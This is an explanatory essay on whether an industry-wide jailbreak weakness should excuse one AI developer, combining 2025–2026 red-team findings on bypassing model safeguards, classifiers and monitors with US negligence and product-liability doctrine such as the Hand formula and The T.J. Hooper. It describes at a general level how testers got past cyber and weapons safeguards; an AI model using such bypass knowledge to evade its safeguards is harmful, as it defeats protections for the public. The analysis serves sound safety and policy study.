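# Whether an industry-wide jailbreak weakness should excuse a single AI developer

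## What the defence claims and the terms needed to judge it

The shared-weakness defence is the argument that a court or regulator should excuse an AI developer when someone gets past its model's safeguards, because rival models have the same weakness. It became a practical matter on 12 June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, a model the AI company Anthropic had released three days earlier. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It added that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some bypass of this kind, that other models could do what Fable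 had done, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they get past

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that the model gives help its developer meant it to withhold. Jailbreaks are most worrying in misuse-capable models, which could give serious help to a criminal or attacker if their safeguards failed. Developers of such models use more than one safeguard. For Fable 5, Anthropic listed safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

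In safety training, or refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block dangerous ones. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Access controls govern who may use what. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Monitoring means searching past use for patterns of misuse, and Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose.

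The layers overlap on purpose, an approach known as defence in depth. An attacker who persuades the model to act against its training still has to get past the classifiers, and monitoring may catch an attacker who does both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), which surveys the methods that the industry body's members use or are researching, called the field nascent and documented the known limits of its methods.

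Stronger layers also block more legitimate requests, because a classifier can mistake harmless requests for harmful ones as well as the reverse. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin. Widening the margin stops more attackers but also turns away more honest programmers. Some jailbreaks matter very little because they unlock only what the developer blocked out of caution, within that margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) put every jailbreak of Fable reported up to 30 June in that minor class. The government had treated Amazon's finding as far more serious, and four days earlier *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had described the severity as still contested.

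### Universal is not the same as industry-wide

A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks many kinds of forbidden request on a given model, while a narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few. Testers define "universal" differently. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, perhaps in unrelated fields. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), required the technique to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyberattacks. A developer's assurance that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore means little unless one knows which definition the developer is using.

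An industry-wide weakness is one found in the models of all or nearly all developers. A universal jailbreak is defined instead by the range of requests it unlocks, so it can work on one company's model and fail on another's. When FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models in July 2026, it found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A weakness can also be industry-wide without being universal, if a trick that works on every model on the market unlocks only a single minor request.

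"Industry-wide" can describe a stronger or a weaker claim. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines a transferable jailbreak as a prompt made for one model that also draws harmful behaviour from a different one. If one technique transfers to every model, the developers share a flaw in a strong sense. Anthropic made a weaker claim in June, that every safeguard falls to some narrow jailbreak, though not necessarily the same one. That can be true even if one developer's safeguards are much stronger than the rest.

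### Four claims in one sentence

"Everyone has this weakness" can carry at least four meanings, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The defence may mean that no rival does better. That is a claim about industry custom, what firms in a trade usually do, and it matters to the legal question of how far common practice shows that a firm took enough care. Testers can check whether it is true. In FAR.AI's tests, the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. Newer models differ too. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of breaking chemical-weapons safeguards in one attempt at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic said that safeguards across the industry all had some gap, but it never argued that they were equal, and it called Fable's substantially more effective than those of any earlier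 model.

A stronger claim is that no one *can* do better. This concerns the state of the art, meaning what was technically feasible at the time, whether or not anyone did it. A court would have to decide whether the developer had a safer option. An industry-wide weakness doesn't settle that, because a whole industry can neglect a cheap precaution that any developer could have taken. Nor does the impossibility of a perfect safeguard show that no one could have built a better one. CNAS accepts that all models are vulnerable in principle, because a model learns where to refuse from training data and never generalises perfectly from it, but adds that developers can in practice make attacks much harder. What happened next with Fable fits that view, since a considerable though imperfect improvement took less than three weeks. Anthropic says that by the end of June it had trained a new classifier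 that blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases, though it also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding.

A developer may also claim that the attacker would simply have used another model. This claim is about whether better safeguards would have changed the outcome, not how careful the developer was. Courts treat that question as one of causation, and regulators treat it as one of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already possible with other tools. Anthropic reported that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Those results support the claim only for those flaws. Anthropic's post also described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than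 any other model, so a jailbreak that released the full ability of the model underneath Fable would have given an attacker capabilities that no rival model could supply.

The complaint that it is unfair to single out one firm raises a question of equal treatment, which is whether a regulator may act against one company while others in the same position carry on. A developer could win that argument and still have an unsafe model. Whether the others are in the same position also needs proof, since the same safeguards leave more risk on a more capable model. The government made roughly this argument in June. An administration official said that rival models did not pose the same national security risk because they did not exceed the capability level Mythos had reached, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

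### Negligence

Under US law, a person who sues over harm usually claims negligence and must prove duty, breach, causation and harm. For example, a grocer must take reasonable care for the safety of customers (duty). An employee notices spilled oil and leaves it for an hour (breach). A customer who would not have fallen on a clean floor slips on the oil (causation) and breaks a wrist (harm).

The duty does not depend on a contract. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so a stranger whom a criminal attacks with a model's help may have a claim against the developer. They also warn that the outcome is uncertain. They found little if any case law on companies that build general-purpose models, and some courts have shielded manufacturers, including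 gun makers, from liability for foreseeable misuse.

The shared-weakness defence mainly concerns breach and causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a powerful model without reasonably effective safeguards, after which a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. In their example, the criminal could not have done this without the model, or if the model had had decent safeguards. If the criminal could also have used an equally capable and equally unprotected rival model, the company would have been just as careless, but the plaintiff would find it harder to prove that this carelessness caused the damage.

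In deciding breach, courts generally treat a firm's failure to follow its industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. A firm that follows those customs may still be negligent, and the usual authority for this is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 tugboat case.

### The Hand formula

If common practice does not settle what care requires, a court needs some other way to decide. The best-known one comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 decision of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and sank, with no crew member aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent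 if

B < P × L

The court thought it fair to require the owner to keep someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless there was an excuse for the absence.

Suppose a landlord has icy steps and salt costs $10. If there is a one in 200 chance that a visitor will fall, and a fall would cost $20,000, the expected loss is $100, so the landlord ought to spread the salt. A $5,000 heating system would be too much to ask. If the salt only halves the chance of a fall, it still prevents $50 of expected loss for $10, and the landlord still has to use it. A precaution can be required even when it falls well short of a complete cure, so the impossibility of perfect jailbreak resistance does not settle whether a developer should be excused.

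Other landlords' conduct is not a term in the inequality and matters only as evidence. If the neighbours all salt their steps, B is probably small. A rival's working classifier is the same kind of evidence against an AI developer, though B must include the honest users a stricter classifier turns away as well as the engineering cost.

Other models affect the other side of the inequality, the expected loss that a precaution prevents. Suppose that nine in ten attackers who met a refusal would go on to succeed with a rival's model. Fixing this model then prevents only a tenth of the expected loss, so even a fix that looked inexpensive may cost more than the loss it prevents. This arithmetic is sound for each developer taken alone, but if all of them rely on it, each can point to the others and none has to fix the weakness.

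The formula is more a way to organise an argument than a calculation courts perform. Judges normally tell jurors only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and nobody has good figures for P or L when harms are rare and very large.

### Strict liability and design defects

Under strict liability, a firm may have to pay for harm it caused even if it took all due care. The most relevant form here covers defective products. A stepladder with a cracked rung has a manufacturing defect, because it left the factory different from the plan. If the plan itself leaves out the brace that stops the legs from folding, every ladder the firm sells has a design defect, however carefully workers assembled it. A jailbreak weakness usually comes with every copy of a model, so it resembles a design defect.

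Many US courts decide whether a design is defective with a risk-utility test, which weighs the harm a safer version would prevent against the burden of adopting it. Often the plaintiff must also identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer one that the maker could practicably have used. This test is close to Hand's comparison, so van der Merwe and colleagues describe products liability as a mix of standards, some strict and some nearer to negligence, that varies from state to state. They also raise the threshold question of whether software is a product at all. As of May 2024 the most common answer appeared to be no, except where the software is part of a physical product, but they thought at least some states' courts might classify AI systems as products.

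### Relative and absolute thresholds

Courts usually look back at harm that has already happened, but a regulator or a company's safety officer has to set limits beforehand. They can use a relative threshold, which sets the limit by comparison with other models or tools, or an absolute threshold, which fixes the level of risk whatever others do, like a posted speed limit. A relative threshold allows more risk when the other models or tools become riskier, just as a driver told to keep up with the traffic can go faster when everyone else does.

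Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, published after Fable's return, includes a relative measure of how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A zero on this measure makes the whole finding merely informational. One worked example concerns Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when the example assumes no other tool could, would rate as more severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model's behaviour is identical, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating system the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November also considers capability gain.

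Company safety frameworks, as described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), are closer to an absolute threshold. The developer sets a capability level in advance and adds safeguards once a model reaches that level and could enable serious harm without them.

Some standards combine the two. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards sets a fixed bar by defining the attacks that a frontier model should withstand, but FAR.AI based it entirely on defences that peer developers already use. A company that fails it can hardly say that no rival does better. If the whole industry had been weak when FAR.AI wrote the standard, though, the bar would also have been low.

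## Checking whether developers really share the weakness

A court or regulator has to establish whether developers really share the weakness, and in what sense, before it weighs the shared-weakness defence. Developers share a weakness in kind if an attacker can get past the safeguards of every one of their models. They share it in degree only if the attack takes about the same effort everywhere and yields about as much. Similarly, a burglar with enough time can open any safe, but testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled tester with tools. A jeweller who bought the weakest safe on the market could not excuse the purchase by saying that burglars can open them all.

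Tests from 2025 and 2026 indicate that the leading developers share the same kind of weakness. They also show that its severity varies widely between developers, between successive models from one developer, and even between topics on a single model.

### What to measure

The most common measurement is the number of hours that experts need to find a bypass. This number is a rough guide to how much effort an attack would take, but it depends on the testers' skill, their software and how much the developer lets them see. Two results are comparable only if those conditions are similar.

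Testers should also record how much the bypass allows. CNAS proposes that officials consider both the range of requests it works on and its depth, meaning whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an agentic task, in which the model works through many steps with software tools. Depth matters especially for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each turn faces a steep rise in effort and gets worse results.

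The success rate is the share of attempts that get through. A low rate gives little protection if attempts are cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the one-attempt rates that Gray Swan published in November for chemical-weapons safeguards, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and about 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. The formula treats attempts as independent, which real ones are not, since attackers learn from failures and developers ban accounts. Still, it shows that for any p above zero, the chance of success approaches certainty as n grows. An attacker can break both models, but GPT-6.2 Astra takes about four times as many attempts.

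The faster a developer detects and repairs a bypass, the less time it stays useful. OpenAI's automated search for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol found a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. After OpenAI added further safeguards, the same attack succeeded on none. Someone should also test the repair on the version the public uses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in April 2026, and OpenAI then updated them. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

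Finally, a comparison has to account for what each model can do without its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 reached 78% of the test's milestones and GPT-5.5 reached 34%, so an equally easy bypass would be more dangerous with Mythos 5.

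Some jailbreaks also make the model perform worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two on Claude Opus 4 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic. The model's score on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and to 49% with the other. The jailbreak that OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 Sol barely affected performance. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

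### How long models held out against the UK institute

The UK institute has tested models from most of the leading developers, so its results are the closest thing to a common measure. In a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) summarised two years of this work. The institute had jailbroken every model it had tried. It needed about ten minutes for one model, using a public attack, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Across the latest models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

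Differences between topics were just as large. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, because the developer had put dedicated effort into the biological safeguards. Davies thinks this partly explains why public evidence about jailbreaks seems so contradictory. Within days of a company reporting that its model is very robust on biology, people on social media can report making it produce something vile, and both reports can be accurate. A comparison of two developers therefore has to use the same topic for both.

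Davies attributes the improvement to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to greater capability. In a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust, and capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, according to the talk's summary). If resistance comes mainly from effort, a jailbreak that takes 30 minutes may be better evidence to a court of the developer's spending than of the technology's limits. However, Davies did not name the models and called attack time a rough measure.

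In 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in agentic settings. The time was slightly shorter than the seven hours Davies reported in 2025, but the testers had improved since then. In February the institute had developed an automated method that CNAS describes as the strongest yet for attacking models whose internal workings are hidden. A safeguard that lasted six hours in April might have lasted much longer against the previous year's testers.

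The institute then tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, as OpenAI reported in July. Some of these jailbreaks allowed long agentic tasks and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. However, unlike a real attacker, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and could see the classifiers' verdicts in real time. By launch, OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks that the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

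FAR.AI's failure in July to find a universal jailbreak for the same model is consistent with this. A failed search shows that a bypass is hard to find under that search's conditions, and the institute's testers had inside information to guide their search.

### Anthropic's classifier tests

Some of the best evidence that a developer can make a learned safeguard very hard to break comes from Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic gave red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its flaws, eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The red-teamers competed for bounties by looking for one technique that would get detailed answers to all eight. Automated graders compared each answer with what an unguarded model would have given. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew at least half as much detail on more than five questions, and as universal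 if it did so on all eight.

The red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. In an older design, they had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and four of those were universal. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities. Finding only one is encouraging, but it is too little evidence to say exactly how much better the new system is. The new system also refused less ordinary traffic than the older one (0.05% compared with 0.073%), so the improvement did not come from turning away more honest users.

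The result is limited because all eight questions concerned weapons and none concerned cyberattacks. More importantly, bounty hunters had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the design just before the final one. Expert testers from outside the bounty programme then found several, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The significance of finding no universal jailbreak therefore depends on who looked, for how long and with what tools.

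The paper covers only Anthropic's systems, so its figures cannot be used to rank developers. But they make it hard to argue that every safeguard can be broken as quickly as the weakest ones in Davies's talk.

### Whether testers had a universal jailbreak of Fable 5

Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The model's system card, published three days earlier, included the UK institute's report that it had broken some of the cyber safeguards within hours. These claims are consistent only because of how Anthropic defines "universal jailbreak".

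Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak of Fable as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. After a few hours, the institute had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The institute then took about two more days to extend it to agentic tasks, where it sometimes allowed several malicious steps. The testers could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, but they were working on changes that might make this possible.

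Anthropic's statement was therefore accurate about whole cyber tasks, but readers could wrongly take it to cover single answers as well. The institute's first jailbreak might have counted as universal under FAR.AI's three-quarters rule, but the institute did not publish the share of questions on which the jailbreak worked.

The institute warned against concluding from these few hours and the six hours for GPT-5.5 that the two models are about equally weak. It said that the time and effort involved did not measure Fable's relative robustness and were not directly comparable with its tests of other models. Its results for Fable were interim and came from a compressed testing period, during which it had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

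Anthropic's other tests suggest that Fable was hard to break. In a public competition, attackers made about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on single tasks. The rules made the job harder because attackers could not run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

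An automated attacker that could rewind did only slightly better. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. This is better evidence of a difference in degree than hours taken from separate tests, because one attacker faced several models on the same kind of task. But all the models were Anthropic's, so the result shows how much one company improved and doesn't cover its rivals.

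### Newer models

In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, whose underlying model was better at building cyberattacks than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model includes tests by three outside firms. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. Four of its sessions ended with a working attack, but in each a second, less capable model had supplied critical steps. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker drew useful information on two of 200 questions, both on topics with legitimate as well as harmful uses. In Anthropic's own automated test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

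OpenAI reported a larger change from one model to the next. In its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5%.

Comparing a new model with older ones can make the new model look more resistant than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one test that used a fixed set of prompts generated by automated attackers instructed to jailbreak the company's earlier models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. Astra also did better than they did against attackers that could adapt during a conversation and that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. Both tests measured the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public version.

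### Open-weight models

The classifiers and monitoring in these tests run on systems that the developer controls. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. A user with a private copy can leave out the classifiers, escape the developer's monitoring and retrain the model until it stops refusing. If someone later discovers a weakness, the developer cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

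Davies reported much less progress on open-weight models than on closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. According to the talk's summary, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise.

When a developer says that every model has the same weakness, it matters which models the developer means. A developer that runs a closed model has protections that no one can enforce on a downloaded copy, so it cannot show that its safeguards were as good as anyone's by pointing to models whose users can remove the safeguards. Whether an attacker could have used an open-weight model instead is relevant to whether the developer caused the harm, which is a separate question.

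### Why no learned safeguard is likely to be perfect

The best argument that the weakness is universal builds on CNAS's point that models learn which requests to refuse from examples. Those examples cover a tiny fraction of the practically unlimited possible prompts, so the learned boundary between acceptable and dangerous requests will almost certainly be wrong somewhere.

In most uses of machine learning, a few errors hardly matter because ordinary users seldom run into them, but attackers look for them. If a classifier misses one dangerous request in 100,000, someone who tries a handful will probably never get one through, whereas an automated search that tries a million different requests would find about ten on average.

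More training reduces such errors, but the harm to honest users limits how strict a developer can make the boundary. Attackers also adapt. Cunningham and colleagues designed their system after further testing exposed new weaknesses in its predecessor. Davies has seen attackers respond to every advance with more sophisticated methods, and thinks developers are still far from solving the problem against determined attackers.

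The leading companies largely accept that they share the weakness. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance, and thinks someone will probably find universal jailbreaks of its own models eventually. Both companies benefit from saying so, because it lowers what others can expect of them. The UK institute has no product to defend, and it had broken every model it had tried by December 2025, which supports the companies' view.

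This is a strong argument, though not a mathematical proof, that a bypass exists, which would mean that p in the earlier formula is above zero. It doesn't establish whether p is one in ten or one in a million, and the developer's own work has a large effect on that.

### The inference to avoid

The fact that all models can be broken doesn't show that they are all equally easy to break. People often infer the second claim from the first because the evidence for the first is so good. A developer that relies on the second claim needs separate evidence for it, from tests in which the same people attacked each model with the same access, on the same topic and under the same definition of success.

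| | "All can be broken" | "All are equally easy to break" |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Some bypass exists for every model | A bypass takes about the same effort, and unlocks about as much, on every model |
| Evidence needed | One success against each model | Similar results for every model under the same test conditions |
| Findings so far | The UK institute had broken every model it had tried, according to Davies | Times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours across providers, according to Davies |
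| Verdict | Well supported | Contradicted |
| Use to a developer | Answers a complaint that its safeguards were not perfect | Would answer a complaint that its safeguards were worse than its rivals', if it were true |

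## Negligence: whether common practice sets the standard

Proving that its safeguards were as good as any rival's would not be enough to show that a developer took reasonable care, because the whole industry might be careless. US courts have argued over that possibility since the nineteenth century, mostly in cases about railroads, mines and ships. They now generally treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as the definition of it. The most famous statement of this rule is weaker authority against an AI developer than it first appears, because the judge in that case found no common practice to overrule.

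### A railroad, a mine and an icy roof

The rule most favourable to a developer comes from *Titus v. Bradford* (1890), a decision of Pennsylvania's highest court. A narrow-gauge railroad regularly carried cars built for wider track by lifting their bodies onto its own trucks (wheeled frames). Where a body didn't fit, workers steadied it with hardwood blocks and telegraph wire. One such car began to wobble and a brakeman died. A jury awarded $5,325, according to a student summary, Casebriefs' *Titus v. Bradford, B. & K. R. Co*.

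The court threw out the award. Justice Mitchell called the ordinary usage of a business the "unbending test" of negligence in its methods and equipment. He reasoned that absolute safety is unattainable and that jurors who could condemn the usual way of working would in effect be running the industry. Similarly, a single jury that had heard about one terrible misuse of AI could decide how strict every developer's classifier must be, without hearing from the honest users whom a stricter one would turn away.

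But the court had other reasons to rule for the railroad. None of the plaintiff's witnesses had called the practice dangerous, although one "had his doubts". The brakeman had also worked on these trains for five or six months and knew the risk. A stranger attacked by a criminal who used a model has not accepted any such risk.

Six years earlier, Maine's highest court had taken almost the opposite view in *Mayhew v. Sullivan Mining Co* (1884). Mayhew was a contractor whose men used a platform with him 270 feet down a mine. The company's superintendent had someone cut a ladder hole about three feet by two in the platform, without a rail, a light or a warning, and Mayhew fell 35 feet through it. At trial, the company tried to ask a miner with 25 years' experience whether he had ever seen a railing around such a hole, but the judge refused to allow the question.

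The Maine court agreed with the judge. It said that even proof that every mine "since the days of Tubal-Cain", the metalworker in the Book of Genesis, had left such holes unguarded would not help the company. Ordinary care, the court explained, is the care that prudent people take, not the average care of a group that includes careless people. But the universal practice was hypothetical, and the court doubted that the company could find even one working mine that had left so dangerous a hole without a rail, a light or a warning.

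The US Supreme Court took a position between these two in *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903). A railroad ordered Behymer, a brakeman with three months' experience, onto the roofs of freight cars to release the brakes. Everyone involved knew the roofs were icy. The engine stopped suddenly, Behymer lost his balance, a projecting nail caught his trousers, and he fell between the cars. The railroad wanted the trial court to rule that its liability depended on whether it had handled the train in the usual way.

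Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the US Supreme Court, rejected that argument and called the answer a commonplace. He wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that reasonable prudence sets the standard, whether or not people usually meet it. Freight trains normally bump and jerk, and nobody can complain about that in ordinary conditions. But when a man was on the icy roof of a freight car, a jury could decide that the crew had a duty to stop gently. The company could therefore offer evidence of its usual practice, which the Maine court would have excluded. That practice could not decide the case in the company's favour, as it would have in Pennsylvania.

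### The T.J. Hooper

On 7 March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Hampton Roads in Virginia for New York and New England. Each towed three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day they were in a gale off New Jersey. The last barge in each tow began to leak and its pumps failed. The tugs rescued both crews, and both barges sank on 10 March.

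Government forecasts had given some warning. A station at Arlington broadcast weather reports at 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. On 8 March the morning report predicted increasing winds, and the evening report predicted fresh to strong winds. Four other tugs, also northbound with three loaded barges each, had turned into the breakwater that afternoon and evening. Three of their captains testified, and the trial judge concluded that none of them would have stopped without the radio reports.

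The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* also had radios, but the sets were their own and neither worked properly. The *Hooper*'s was practically useless before the voyage began, and the *Montrose*'s was homemade. The *Montrose*'s captain admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received the reports. The *Hooper*'s captain said he would "quite likely" have done so, although he later qualified the answer.

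The owners of the lost coal blamed both the barge owner and the tug owner. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), Judge Coxe of the federal district court agreed that the barges had been unfit for the voyage. But he found that the tug captains had no reason to seek shelter on 8 March based on the sky or the barometer, so the tug owner was negligent only if it had a duty to provide working radios.

Coxe relied on custom to find that it did. A witness for the tug owner, the captain of one of the tugs that sheltered, had testified that 90% of coastal tugs carried radios. Many of the sets belonged to the captains, but Coxe thought their use was almost a universal practice. The tug owner had therefore done less than nearly everyone else, and would probably have lost even under the Pennsylvania test.

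The tug owner appealed, and Judge Learned Hand wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before he set out the B < P × L formula. Hand upheld the result but disagreed with Coxe about the custom. He found that only one company supplied its tugs with radios and that the others left the matter to their crews. Coxe had counted all the radios on board, whoever had paid for them, while Hand counted only those that tug owners provided.

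Without a custom to rely on, Hand had to explain why the owner should have supplied radios. A suitable set cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. It gave the tugs great protection because they were pulling heavy barges strung out over half a mile and could do little once a storm arrived. No statute required such tugs to carry a receiver, but that did not excuse the owner either.

Hand then considered whether the owner could escape liability by showing that the trade had not generally adopted radios. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts must ultimately decide what care requires, he wrote, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

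Lawyers often quote that last remark, about universal disregard, but it was dictum. The decision did not depend on it, and later courts may follow it but need not. Hand found "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, so the court could say that the careful owners were right and the others too slack. The court therefore ruled only that a firm cannot excuse itself by pointing to other careless firms when some of its competitors already take the precaution.

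### How the remark became a rule

The idea predates Hand, whose opinion cited *Behymer* and several older cases in support. Later judges often treated *Hooper* as if a court had condemned an entire industry. In a 1979 opinion about eye doctors, for example, a Washington judge described it as a case of industry-wide disregard of a needed precaution. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, a paper on AI developers' legal duties, similarly write that going without a radio was common practice. This is wrong on Coxe's findings, and on Hand's it is true only of the tug companies, since many captains carried their own radios.

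The clearest example of a court acting on the remark is the Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen two eye doctors since 1959, mainly about contact lenses, and had complained of irritation from 1963. The doctors first measured the pressure in her eyes in October 1968, when she was 32. She had glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure destroys the optic nerve, and had already lost nearly all her peripheral vision. One of the doctors testified that she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

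Medical experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40. The disease affected 2% to 3% of people above that age but perhaps one in 25,000 below it. The doctors had done what other eye doctors did, and the jury found in their favour.

The state's supreme court reversed the verdict. It called the test simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and held that the doctors had been negligent as a matter of law, so a new jury would decide only the damages. It quoted Holmes and then Hand, ending the quotation just before Hand's sentence about there being no custom at all. In this case the doctors' practice was settled and undisputed, and the court still imposed liability.

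Three of the nine judges agreed with the result but were uneasy about the reasoning. Justice Utter thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call doctors careless when they had taken every usual precaution. He preferred that the court say openly that it was holding the doctors liable without fault, because they could have prevented the harm and an innocent patient should not have to bear it. On that view, *Helling* is closer to strict liability than to negligence.

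The court's treatment of costs is also open to criticism. If one patient in 25,000 has the disease and a test costs, say, $10, finding one case costs $250,000. Saving someone's sight may well be worth that much, but the court did not do this calculation, and it did not consider false alarms. According to *New perspectives on glaucoma screening* (1981), only about one in ten people with raised eye pressure has glaucoma, so pressure tests are justified only alongside tests of the field of vision. A court that ordered an AI developer to use a stricter classifier would make the same mistake if it counted the attacks blocked but not the honest requests refused.

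Washington's legislature responded to *Helling* within about a year. *Physicians and Surgeons—Malpractice—Court Disregard for the Standard of the Profession* (Peizer, 1975) explains that lawmakers meant to undo the decision and restore the earlier rule. The original bill would have judged doctors by the skill and care that others in the profession "practiced". The version that passed required a patient to prove that the doctor had failed to exercise the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession.

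Because of that one-word change, the Supreme Court of Washington held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) that the statute left room for *Helling*. A 54-year-old woman had gone to an eye clinic with blurred vision and borderline pressure readings. She returned 12 times over the next two years, but the doctors never dilated her pupils or tested her field of vision. By the time they diagnosed glaucoma, she was close to functionally blind. The majority reasoned that doctors can possess the skill to give a test even if they don't usually give it. Justice Dolliver, whose description of *Hooper* appears above, dissented on this point and thought the majority had defied the legislature.

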